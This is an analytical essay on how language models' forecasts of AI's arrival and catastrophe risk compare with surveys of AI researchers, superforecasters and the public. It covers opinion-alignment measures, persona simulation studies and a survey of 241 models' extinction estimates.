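The spread of the answers needs as much care as the centre. When each forecaster gives a whole distribution of dates or quantities, the total variance of the pooled forecasts is

average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's mean forecasts

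*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in LEAP's first three surveys, individual experts' uncertainty and disagreement between experts each accounted for about half of the total variation. A comparison that uses only the experts' best guesses would therefore leave out roughly half of that variation.

In the 2023 survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to master every task 11 years earlier than the other respondents expected. There seem to be few comparable surveys of the public outside Europe and North America.

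Fors Connolly and colleagues asked Swedes whether AI will lead to computers or robots that can do all types of jobs as well as humans, and 28.4% said yes. Most respondents said it would never happen, so the survey has no median year to compare with 2047. The share of people who expect an event also differs from its probability. If every Swede thought the chance was 40%, they might all answer no, and the share would be zero. The Swedish question also resembles the one about occupations, for which AI researchers gave a date in the next century.

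Experts and the public agree on at least one question. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) cites a survey in which both AI researchers and the US public gave 2050 as the median date for a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience. The paper's own 67 experts gave the same year, though this group probably overrepresents people who take the idea seriously. If a model also answered 2050, we couldn't tell from that answer which of the three groups it had learned from.

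### The chance of catastrophe

When Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 researchers how likely extinction or permanent disempowerment was, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Kauk reports that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

The mean is higher than the median because most answers are low and a minority are very high. Suppose nine researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 35 and 70%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16%, close to the real figures. If the most worried researcher changed 70% to 7%, the mean would fall to 9% and the median would stay at 5%. The median is the middle researcher's answer, while the mean gives every answer equal weight, so a worried minority can raise it a lot. The real answers can also be summarized by the share of researchers who put the risk at 10% or more, which is 47%. The language models' median of 10% lies between the researchers'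 median and their mean.

Other researchers were asked a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so this probability should be no higher than the first. But the answers were higher, with a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. The two means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Each person saw only one of the questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Naming a specific cause may make the outcome easier to imagine.

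A third version of the question covered the next 100 years, and the answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* quotes the mean for this one wording but not the much lower median.

The mean estimate was lower when the question listed several outcomes. Researchers divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. Respondents had to assume that such machines will exist, which should, if anything, have raised their estimates of the risk. Perhaps seeing the other outcomes led the most worried respondents to give lower figures.

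Other surveys change the event, the time limit or both:

| Group | Event | Time limit | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | None | 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
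| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 2100 | 10% |

The AI experts in the tournament gave a probability of extinction about eight times as high as the superforecasters'. Superforecasters have the better general record, but it is not obvious that they deserve more trust here. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups' forecasts of language models' scores on three benchmarks. The experts had assigned probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that models reached, and the superforecasters had assigned 9%, 7% and 20%. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds the two groups about equally accurate across all 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. These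 results do not show which group is right about extinction, but they weaken the case for preferring the lower number.

News reports sometimes leave out this disagreement. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI as a single figure of about 3%, which was the AI experts' median. The institute later brought together 22 people because they disagreed about the risk. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

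The LEAP figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and they depend on how fast AI advances by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) objects that even the panel's slow-progress scenario describes something close to AGI. An early survey asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality, and the average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first presented this forecast of the panel's vote as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and corrected the wording after readers complained.

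The groups rank differently on the risk of a smaller disaster. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public. So the pattern of sceptical superforecasters and a public more alarmed than experts does not hold for every AI risk.

In Noetel (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 international experts anonymously rated 24 areas of AI risk over three rounds, revising their answers after seeing one another's reasoning. They saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of the areas, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The LEAP experts' median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1%, even assuming rapid progress. Either "catastrophic" covers far smaller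 events in Noetel's study or the two panels disagree greatly.

Individual researchers sometimes publicly give much higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gave more than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no stated time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Alarming figures from named people probably get more news coverage than a survey median, so they may be over-represented in the text models are trained on.

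The largest known effect of wording comes from a survey of college graduates that accompanied the 2022 tournament. According to Grace and colleagues, the graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the organisers asked, and were far lower when the question included example odds of unlikely events. A figure for the public's view of extinction therefore means very little without the wording of the question.

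### Whether the effects will be good

In the 2023 survey, 68% of AI researchers thought that good long-run outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. A model that describes a good future and then warns of extinction could be reproducing this common expert view, so the warning is not necessarily a sign of cautious post-training.

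Experts are generally more hopeful about AI than the public. In LEAP's 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public. The Pew Research Center found a similar divide in 2024, when it surveyed more than 5,000 US adults and more than 1,000 US-based experts who had published on AI. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports that Pew's experts were significantly more optimistic, particularly about medical care, the economy and education. It also notes two limitations of the Pew study, which covered only Americans and drew its public sample from a standing questionnaire panel.

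The gap between experts and the public depends on the topic. About two thirds of LEAP's experts and of its public participants expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. But the public expects AI to matter less overall than the experts do. On a ten-level scale with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8, the public's average forecast for AI's impact by 2040 was 7.25, and the experts' was 8.06. This may partly explain why the public gives lower odds of both great benefits and a major disaster.

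Fors Connolly and colleagues found three groups among the Swedes. The optimists, 47% of the sample, mostly expected medical breakthroughs and better living standards and saw little danger. Another 42% expected medical breakthroughs too, but most of them also foresaw mass unemployment, damage to democracy and uncontrollable superintelligence. The remaining 11% expected little change. A model that reproduced the average Swedish answers would not describe any of these groups well.

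The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts made by the LEAP panel in June and July 2026. The median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, down from about 2.5 million in 2023. With rapid progress, the panel expects rich economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. But it expects people to be hardly any more satisfied with their lives. Average life satisfaction worldwide was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and most of the panel's median forecasts for 2040 are no higher than 5.6. A language model's description of the people of 2050 as healthier, richer and much more fulfilled would match these forecasts on health and wealth but not on life satisfaction.

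Surveys that cover more than AI give it less prominence. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) covers risks of every kind over three periods. Respondents ranked extreme weather first and harmful outcomes of AI fifth for the longest period, which runs to 2036, according to Atelier Horizons' *WEF Global Risks 2026 digest*. These ranks cannot be compared with the probabilities above.

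Experts and the public each hold a range of views, so there is no single expert or public position for a model to match. A model's estimate of a 5% risk of extinction equals the median among AI researchers in 2023, but it is less than a third of their mean and 13 times the superforecasters' median. A claim that a model thinks like experts or ordinary people can be tested only if it specifies the survey, its date, the exact question and the summary statistic.

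## How to measure whom a model's answers represent

After choosing a survey, a date and a question, a researcher still has to measure how close the model's answers are to people's. Representativeness depends on both the centre and the spread of the two distributions, and a single number rarely captures both. Researchers devised most existing measures to study political opinions and values. With some care, these measures also work for forecasts, but it is less clear that the findings about opinions and values apply to forecasts too.

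### Measures of closeness

For their 2023 study, Santurkar and colleagues collected 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls of Americans by the Pew Research Center, and called the collection OpinionQA. Their "alignment" score (the word here means agreement of opinions, not the safety problem) is the average over all questions of

1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of answer options, leaving out refusals, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. To find W, number the options in order and imagine moving answers between options until one distribution turns into the other. W is the smallest total movement that achieves this, counting each share of the answers once for every step it moves. It can't exceed N − 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

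Suppose a survey asks how likely a catastrophe from AI is, with four options from "very unlikely" to "very likely". People choose them in the proportions 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and a model chooses them in the proportions 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. To turn the first distribution into the second, we move 0.3 from the first option to the second and 0.3 from the fourth to the third. Each share moves one step, so W is 0.6 and the score is 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.8. If we number the options 1 to 4, the mean answer is 2.5 for both the people and the model, which hides the fact that 60% of the people answered "very unlikely" or "very likely" and the model never did.

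The table compares this model and three others with the same people, whose answers have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.20.

| Model's answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Alignment score | Jensen-Shannon similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 | 3.1 | 1.04 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.12 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
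| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 4.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The second model's answers have roughly the right spread but are much too worried, and its alignment score is also 0.8. The third model answers at random and scores 0.97. No model could score below 0.5 on this question, because the public is so divided that no set of answers can be very far from the public's. A score of 0.8 is therefore less impressive than it looks, and we should compare it with a benchmark, such as the score random answers get or the score one human group gets when compared with another.

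The last column shows the measure that Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, used to compare a model with people in different countries. If p and q are the shares that the two distributions give to an option, and m is the average of p and q, the similarity is

1 − √(½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m))

with the sums taken over all options. This measure penalises the first model heavily for ignoring two options that most people choose. Its weakness is that it disregards the order of the options. If everyone chooses "very unlikely", a model that always answers "unlikely" and one that always answers "very likely" both get 0. Their alignment scores are 0.67 and 0, which is why Santurkar and colleagues preferred the Wasserstein distance.

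Correlation across questions takes one number per question from the model and one from the people it is compared with, usually the average answer, and measures whether the two rise and fall together. If experts put three dangers at 5%, 10% and 20%, and a model puts them at 30%, 40% and 60%, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the model's figures are three to six times as high. Correlation also ignores how much answers to the same question vary. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports the difference in means, the difference in standard deviations and the Wasserstein distance separately, so readers can see which kind of error a model makes.

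Forecasts have no numbered options, but the Wasserstein distance also works on percentages and years. The nine imaginary researchers estimated the extinction risk at 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 35 and 70%. A model that answers 5% every time differs from them by 14.6 percentage points on average. Dividing this by 100, the largest possible distance, and subtracting the result from 1 gives an alignment score of 0.85. Models that always answer 1% or always answer 10% also score 0.85. The score hardly changes across a tenfold difference in estimated risk, and it is fairly high for all three models even though none of them reflects the researchers' disagreement. For such questions it is better to report the median and the spread separately, or to use a logarithmic scale after deciding how to treat answers of 0%.

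These measures all treat each question separately, so they miss how one person's answers relate to each other. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reviews studies of this problem. In one, simulated philosophers' answers to different questions correlated too strongly. In another, neither persona prompts nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about religion, politics and morality. A model could match the share of Swedes who expect medical breakthroughs and the share who expect mass unemployment, yet get wrong how many expect both. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* therefore warns against mistaking a high score on one measure for genuine agreement.

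The score also depends on how researchers obtain the model's distribution. Santurkar and colleagues read the probabilities that each model gave to the option letters. Others sample many answers, which introduces noise. If a model's true distribution were identical to that of the people in the example, 20 sampled answers would score about 0.92 on average instead of 1. A third method is to ask the model to state a percentage for each option. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares stated percentages with option-letter probabilities on opinion questions and measures how often the two methods produce different most likely answers. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, chose stated percentages because earlier research had found them closer to human distributions.

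However, a model that states percentages may be describing other people's opinions. It might correctly state that 30% of Americans think an AI catastrophe is very likely, yet answer "unlikely" whenever a user asks what will happen. A high score then shows that the model knows public opinion, not that its own answers resemble it. Many later studies ask models for percentages, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2023.

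### The 2023 studies

Santurkar and colleagues compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the US population and 60 groups within it. Each group's answers were closer to the population's than any model's were. Most of the models were about as far from the population as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change.

The base models were closest to people with lower incomes, moderate politics, and Protestant or Catholic beliefs. OpenAI's post-trained models leaned towards liberal, educated and wealthy people, which roughly matches what OpenAI had published about the workers who rated replies for one of its models. Almost none of those workers were 65 or older, and people of that age were among the worst represented in the models' answers. This suggests that the raters influenced the answers, but OpenAI had not disclosed who rated replies for its commercial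 models. AI21's post-trained model still resembled the base models, so post-training doesn't always cause such a shift.

A model can also lean towards a group without representing it well. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.774 with liberals and 0.773 with conservatives, while the post-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 and 0.683. The post-trained model was closer to liberals than to conservatives, but further from liberals than davinci was. This is mainly because it put more than 99% of its probability on one option for most questions, whereas liberals disagree among themselves. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers closely matched the most common answers among liberals and moderates. If post-training does the same to forecasts, an assistant would repeat the most common forecast in some group and omit the other forecasts its members make.

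They also told the models to answer as members of 22 groups, using 500 of the most contentious questions. Most models moved modestly closer to each group's views, but by about the same amount for every group, so the groups that had been badly represented were still represented worse than the others. The models also didn't match the same groups on every topic. Even text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives on religion.

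Durmus and colleagues extended the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, which has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model, whose default answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Its answers could still differ widely from those of people in these countries. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy in the surveys.

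When the prompt asked how someone from a given country would respond, the model's answers became most similar to that country's. On some questions, though, this replaced one distortion with another. When asked about sex between unmarried adults with no country mentioned, the model called it morally unacceptable 0.8% of the time. When asked how a Russian would answer, it did so 73.9% of the time, compared with about 31% of actual Russians. It gave "morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5%, though 42% of Russians chose that answer. The model's answers shifted in the right direction but greatly exaggerated how far and how uniformly Russians differ from its default answers. A prompt to answer "as an AI safety researcher" could well exaggerate researchers' views in the same way and show far less disagreement than real surveys of them do.

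The two studies differ on post-training. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. Varying the amount of this training is different from comparing a post-trained model with a base model, and they tested only one developer's system. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that post-training always moves answers towards the same people's opinions.

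### Newer models on present opinions and values

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, applied the OpinionQA score to 144 questions from the World Values Survey in 66 countries. They tested eight models, and GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. The familiar differences between countries remained, with DeepSeek-R1 scoring 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt. Although DeepSeek-R1 is a Chinese model, its answers weren't especially close to those of people in China, and its pattern across countries resembled GPT-4's. This suggests that the developer's nationality matters less than what the models have in common, perhaps training on web text with a large share of English.

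Durmus and colleagues found that translating questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring the model closer to speakers of those languages. But Liu and colleagues found that using a country's language improved the score in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. For China, writing the prompt in Chinese instead of English raised GPT-5's score from 0.835 to 0.860. Telling it in English to answer as a Chinese person raised it more, to 0.895. The two studies may disagree because of better models, more languages, or the switch from token probabilities to stated percentages.

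Naming a country doesn't always bring a model's answers closer to those of its population. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which doing so helped later GPT models for 71–81% of countries. The form of the request also matters. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions from the same survey to four models. They told each model that the user came from a certain country, asked it to answer as a person from that country, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer. For GPT-5.4, role-play reduced the distance from the real answers by 0.031 on a 0-to-1 scale, and prediction by 0.073. Prediction also worked best for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well with role-play and prediction.

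Even then, GPT-5.4's remaining distance was 0.270. Some of it was unavoidable, because the model gave one answer to each question and a single answer can't match a divided public. The predictions improved most on religion, gender roles and work, where differences between countries are well known, and remained poor on trust in institutions and on democracy. National differences in expectations about AI get much less coverage, so prediction may help less there.

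A model's description of a population can also be out of date. Daryani and colleagues placed 40 countries on a two-dimensional map of cultural values, using survey data and, separately, the answers of four models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.6-Plus). When the prompt named the country, the models' positions were 0.15 to 0.24 units from the country's latest surveyed position. These positions are fairly accurate, given that a typical country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

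But Daryani and colleagues found that the survey that best matched each of Gemini's answers was on average 4.5 years older than the latest one. For Claude, the average gap was 7.0 years. Mentioning the year of the latest survey in the prompt made almost no difference. The models also understated change. In ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the typical movement in the models' answers was between 45% and 68% of the real movement. Six other countries had clearly reversed direction, and the models reproduced the reversal in 4 of 24 cases.

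Values change slowly, so a lag of a few years matters little in these studies. Expectations about AI change much faster: researchers' forecasts shifted by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. If models lag as far behind on this subject, they could describe researchers' views accurately one year and badly the next.

### How well models match economists

The studies above compare models with ordinary people, whereas *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compares 15 models with leading academic economists. The economists belong to panels that regularly vote on propositions about topics such as trade, taxes and financial regulation, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The data include 885 propositions and 45,983 individual votes by 179 economists. Each model voted once on each proposition, at temperature 0. The votes mostly express judgments about policy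 and evidence, so they are closer to present opinions than to long-range forecasts.

The models gave the economists' most common answer on 45% to 65% of the propositions. The economists themselves gave it 52% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models gave it more often than that. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest correlation with the economists' average vote, at 0.78.

The models did worse on propositions that divided the economists. They also made larger errors on more recent propositions, but about three quarters of that trend disappeared once Gürdal and Torul accounted for disagreement and uncertainty among the economists. Disagreement lowers accuracy partly through arithmetic, because when no answer has majority support, even a well-informed voter will often miss the most common one. The result still matters for questions about AI, because experts disagree about extinction far more than about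 most textbook economics. If the pattern carries over, a model should match expert opinion least well on the questions people most want to ask.

The models also agreed with each other much more than the economists did. On average, two models gave the same answer 69.4% of the time and two economists 39.1%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because exact matches are more common when fewer options are in use, and the models chose "strongly agree" in only 0.1% of cases, compared with 13.1% for the economists. But the average correlation between two models' votes was also higher, at 0.65 compared with 0.37 for two economists. On the most divisive third of the propositions, pairs of models agreed 61% of the time and pairs of economists 31%.

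Models from different developers agreed almost as often as models from the same developer, so the answers in Kauk's survey of 241 language models are far from 241 independent opinions. A narrow range of answers would therefore be weak evidence that the question has a clear answer.

Gürdal and Torul also looked for signs that the models were recalling the panels' published votes. If they were, the models' errors should jump for propositions published after their training data ends. Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors jumped, but Claude 3 Haiku's did not. Both models are old, and two models are too few to show how common such recall is.

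Nearly all the models also agreed with Nobel laureates more often than with other economists on the same proposition, by up to 3 percentage points. This fits the idea that prominent people have more influence on training data. The effect is small, but a similar one could draw models towards famous researchers' estimates of AI risk.

### Expectations about the economy

Research on economic expectations is more relevant to speculative answers, although it covers months or a few years instead of decades. In 2023 work summarised in Marginal Revolution's *What do LLMs expect for the economy?*, J. Leland Bybee gave a model Wall Street Journal articles from 1984 to 2021 and recorded its predictions for various economic and financial variables. The predictions closely matched surveys of professional forecasters, individual investors and chief financial officers.

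The model also made some of the same mistakes. Its economic forecasts reacted too little to news, as consensus forecasts do, and it predicted that past stock returns would continue. Shared mistakes are better evidence of imitation than shared successes, because a model that reasoned well from the news would agree with good forecasters but would be less likely to share their errors. The match persisted for articles published after the model's training data ended, so Bybee concludes that the model had learned general habits of expectation and was not recalling particular survey results. A language model could likewise have learned how people typically think about new technology, and could apply this to AI without having read any survey about AI.

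*Representative Agents in Disguise* (Rillo, 2025) examined whether models also reproduce the differences between people. The New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations asks Americans each month what they expect to happen to inflation and house prices over the next year. Rillo gave the model Llama 3 8B the demographic details of 200 respondents, added a local news article for most of them each month, and collected 13 months of simulated answers.

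The average simulated forecast followed the human average fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76 for inflation and 0.47 for house prices, though 13 months is a short period. The differences between groups almost disappeared in the simulation. Men in the real survey expected inflation 2.07 percentage points lower than women did, but the simulated gap was 0.20 points. Real respondents with a college degree gave forecasts 3.6 points lower than those with only a high-school education, while the two simulated groups gave practically identical forecasts.

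Rillo also measured where the variation came from. Among real respondents, lasting differences between individuals accounted for 47% of the variation in inflation forecasts, and the month of the survey for about 2%. In the simulation, these differences accounted for 6% and the month for 37%. A real pessimist tends to stay pessimistic, but the simulated people all changed their forecasts together as the news changed. Llama 3 8B is a small model, but Rillo found similar results with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

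Knowledge of later events is a further difficulty. Rillo told two models to forecast the economy as of June 2019 and searched their replies for signs that they knew about the pandemic. Some knowledge did leak through. "COVID-19" or "pandemic" appeared in 11.6% of one model's replies when its written reasoning was included, and in 0.4% without the reasoning. With a broader list of terms, the share was 95.6% with the reasoning, but this greatly overstates the leak. The list included "supply chain", and the share was already 79.6% for forecasts made as of June 2018, which covered a period before the pandemic.

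A model can't use hindsight when it forecasts 2100, since no training document records what happened. But hindsight can still affect a comparison between a current model and an old survey. A model from 2026 that answers the 2023 questions about superhuman AI may draw on three years of progress that the researchers surveyed hadn't seen, and telling it to ignore that progress may not prevent this.

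It would help to test beliefs about both the present and the future of the same subject. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a suitable survey, which asks people in the UK about current and expected inflation. The study gives OpenAI's GPT the same questions, along with demographic personas and recent price data to approximate what respondents knew at the time.

### Models in place of survey respondents

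Some researchers hope to use simulated respondents, sometimes called silicon samples, where real ones are expensive or hard to reach. This would be attractive for questions about AI, since few surveys cover the public outside Europe and North America. The best evidence for this approach comes from survey experiments, in which randomly chosen groups see different versions of a message or question. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites a study in which simulated respondents predicted how these differences affected people's answers about as well as human forecasters did. Predicting these effects is harder than reproducing a national average, because the simulation has to capture how answers change.

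Gong and colleagues show that how accurately a model represents a group's opinions depends on the task it is given. They took 84 political questions from a survey of about 60,000 Americans and divided the respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. They asked GPT-4o-mini to answer each question 20 times as a member of each group, and also asked it once to estimate the percentage of the group that would choose each option. The direct estimate was closer to the group's real distribution of answers than the 20 simulated answers were in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of group and question.

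The direct estimates improved most on the spread of answers. The standard deviation of the role-played answers was too low by 0.423 on average, and that of the direct estimates was too high by 0.042. Twenty independent answers should give nearly the right standard deviation, so the small sample does not explain the shortfall. The model evidently had information about how much people disagree but didn't reproduce that disagreement when it played them one at a time. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the training data may have included summaries of the survey, though they think it unlikely that these covered the individual groups.

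The strongest evidence against simulated respondents is that they understate the differences surveys exist to measure, such as the gap between men and women, which shrank tenfold in Rillo's results. More detailed information about each person can help. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* mentions improvements from fine-tuning on survey data and from basing simulated people on interviews with real ones. Both methods need the kind of human data the simulation was meant to replace. The paper also cites a study in which a conventional statistical model did as well as the best simulated respondents.

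Letting the model invent the respondents introduces another bias. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked them to describe the person behind each one. The questionnaires contained no information about race, religion or politics. GPT-4o described 99% of the people as white, 85% as agnostic and 0.1% as conservative. These are older models, and the questionnaires were themselves simulated, but a poll of such a population about the future of AI would be badly skewed by its makeup.

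These comparisons measure how closely a model's answers match people's, but they cannot by themselves show what caused any resemblance. A study of US Supreme Court cases therefore adds the training corpus to the comparison.

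## Model forecasts of AI's arrival and dangers, compared with human ones

Few studies have compared language models' forecasts of AI's arrival or dangers with human ones. Kauk's study of the extinction question is the most informative, and it found that the models' answers were far closer to one another than AI researchers' answers are.

### One question, 241 models

On 6 November 2026, Kauk sent the researchers' survey question word for word to models on OpenRouter, a platform that offers models from many developers. The analysis covers 241 models from 33 developers. Kauk asked each model the question five times at each of its reasoning settings, from no reasoning to maximum effort, without web access. Each answer had to include a probability between 0 and 1, a 90% interval for it, the most likely cause from a list of four, and an explanation of at most 150 words. The queries cost about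 $35 in total, so variants of the design would be inexpensive to run.

At default settings, the models' median estimate was 10.0% and their mean was 10.2%. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 23.0 for the researchers. The models agree less closely in relative terms, since the top of their range is about four and a half times the bottom.

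Whether the models' answers match the researchers' depends on the statistic. The models' median is twice the researchers' median of 5%, but their mean is more than a third below the researchers' mean of 16.2%. The two groups may look similar in the share who gave an answer of 10% or more, which was 47% of researchers and about half or more of the models. The models' answers clearly vary less, however, because few were close to zero or very high.

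Kauk also examined which kinds of model gave higher estimates, and reports the differences as odds ratios. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so an odds ratio of 1.25 turns an estimate of 10% into one of 12.2%. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for the estimate | Odds ratio for the upper bound of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the price | 1.29 (1.16–1.43) | 1.49 (1.35–1.65) |
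| One year newer | 1.06 (0.92–1.22) | 1.21 (1.05–1.38) |
| Chinese instead of US developer | 1.25 (1.03–1.52) | 1.38 (1.14–1.69) |
| No reasoning instead of medium | 1.05 (1.00–1.11) | 0.93 (0.88–0.98) |
| Maximum reasoning instead of medium | 1.07 (0.99–1.15) | 1.14 (1.05–1.23) |

Price has the clearest effect. A typical model's estimate rises from 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. Kauk reasonably uses price as a rough measure of capability, though developers also set prices for commercial reasons. The difference between Chinese and US developers is less certain, because a joint test of all the regions was not significant at the usual threshold (P = 0.069).

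Newer models' risk estimates varied less than older models' but were not higher. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points among those released from then on. More reasoning barely changed the estimate, though maximum effort raised its upper bound by 2.7 points.

### Whether averaging created the narrow range

Comparing these spreads is open to objection because each model's figure is the average of five answers, which reduces random variation, while each researcher answered only once. We can estimate how much this matters from Kauk's reliability figures. For a single run, lasting differences between models and their settings accounted for 54% of the variance, and differences between runs accounted for the rest. For the average of five runs, lasting differences accounted for 85%.

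The variance of the averaged answers is 4.6², or about 21.2, and 85% of that is 18.0. This lasting part is the same size whether we average or not, and it makes up 54% of the variance of single answers. The variance of single answers is therefore 18.0/0.54, or about 33.3, which gives

standard deviation of single answers ≈ √33.3 ≈ 5.8 percentage points

The result is approximate because Kauk calculated reliability over 648 combinations of model and setting instead of the 241 default answers. But 5.8 is only a quarter of 23.0, so averaging explains very little of the difference.

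One model's answers to the same question have a standard deviation of about 3.9 points between runs, based on the remaining 46% of the variance of 33.3. If the model had learned the experts' individual answers and drew one at random each time, the standard deviation would be about 23 points. So neither sampling one model repeatedly nor surveying many models recovers the experts' disagreement.

Models also agree closely on questions unrelated to AI risk. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 football matches, and their forecasts were so alike that averaging them improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 over that of a typical model. Good shared evidence could explain this agreement. When the models could consult current information, the best one was about as accurate as the bookmakers' odds, with a Brier score of 0.497 against 0.498. It is harder to identify shared evidence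 that would lead 241 models to a 10% chance of extinction, apart from what people have written about it.

### Why most answers name loss of control

When Kauk asked for the most likely cause, 88% of answers named "rogue AI", meaning loss of control over machines far more intelligent than people. Another 10% named competition between companies or countries, 1% named accidents caused by careless organisations, and almost none named malicious use. This agreement seems to come from fiction, but it could also come from AI-safety writing, where loss of control is the central worry, or from the choice of options.

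The options probably account for some of this result. The question concerns extinction or permanent disempowerment, and a world run by machines that nobody can control is already close to permanent disempowerment. A terrorist attack or an industrial accident would have to kill nearly everyone, or lead to permanent disempowerment, to qualify. The options also overlap. The description of the competitive race includes actors who "cede control to AIs", so a model describing a race that ends in loss of control could choose either option. Kauk shuffled the options for every query, which rules out an order effect, but included no option for other causes. The 88% therefore reflects a choice among four causes rather than what the models would name unprompted.

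This question makes it hard to separate fiction from safety writing, because the same option fits both. The wording of free explanations is more helpful. Opper's *AI Roundtable Open Poll*, an informal poll by an AI company, asked models to justify a probability of catastrophe in their own words. The answers mention misspecified rewards, Goodhart's law (a measure stops being useful once a system optimises for it) and instrumental convergence (the argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to acquire resources). These terms come from technical writing on AI safety and are rarely used in films about robot uprisings. The evidence is weak, though, because the poll's question was full of jargon and required a mathematical model, which would steer any language model towards technical prose. Kauk has published all the explanations from the 241 models, so someone could count such terms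 in answers to a plainer question.

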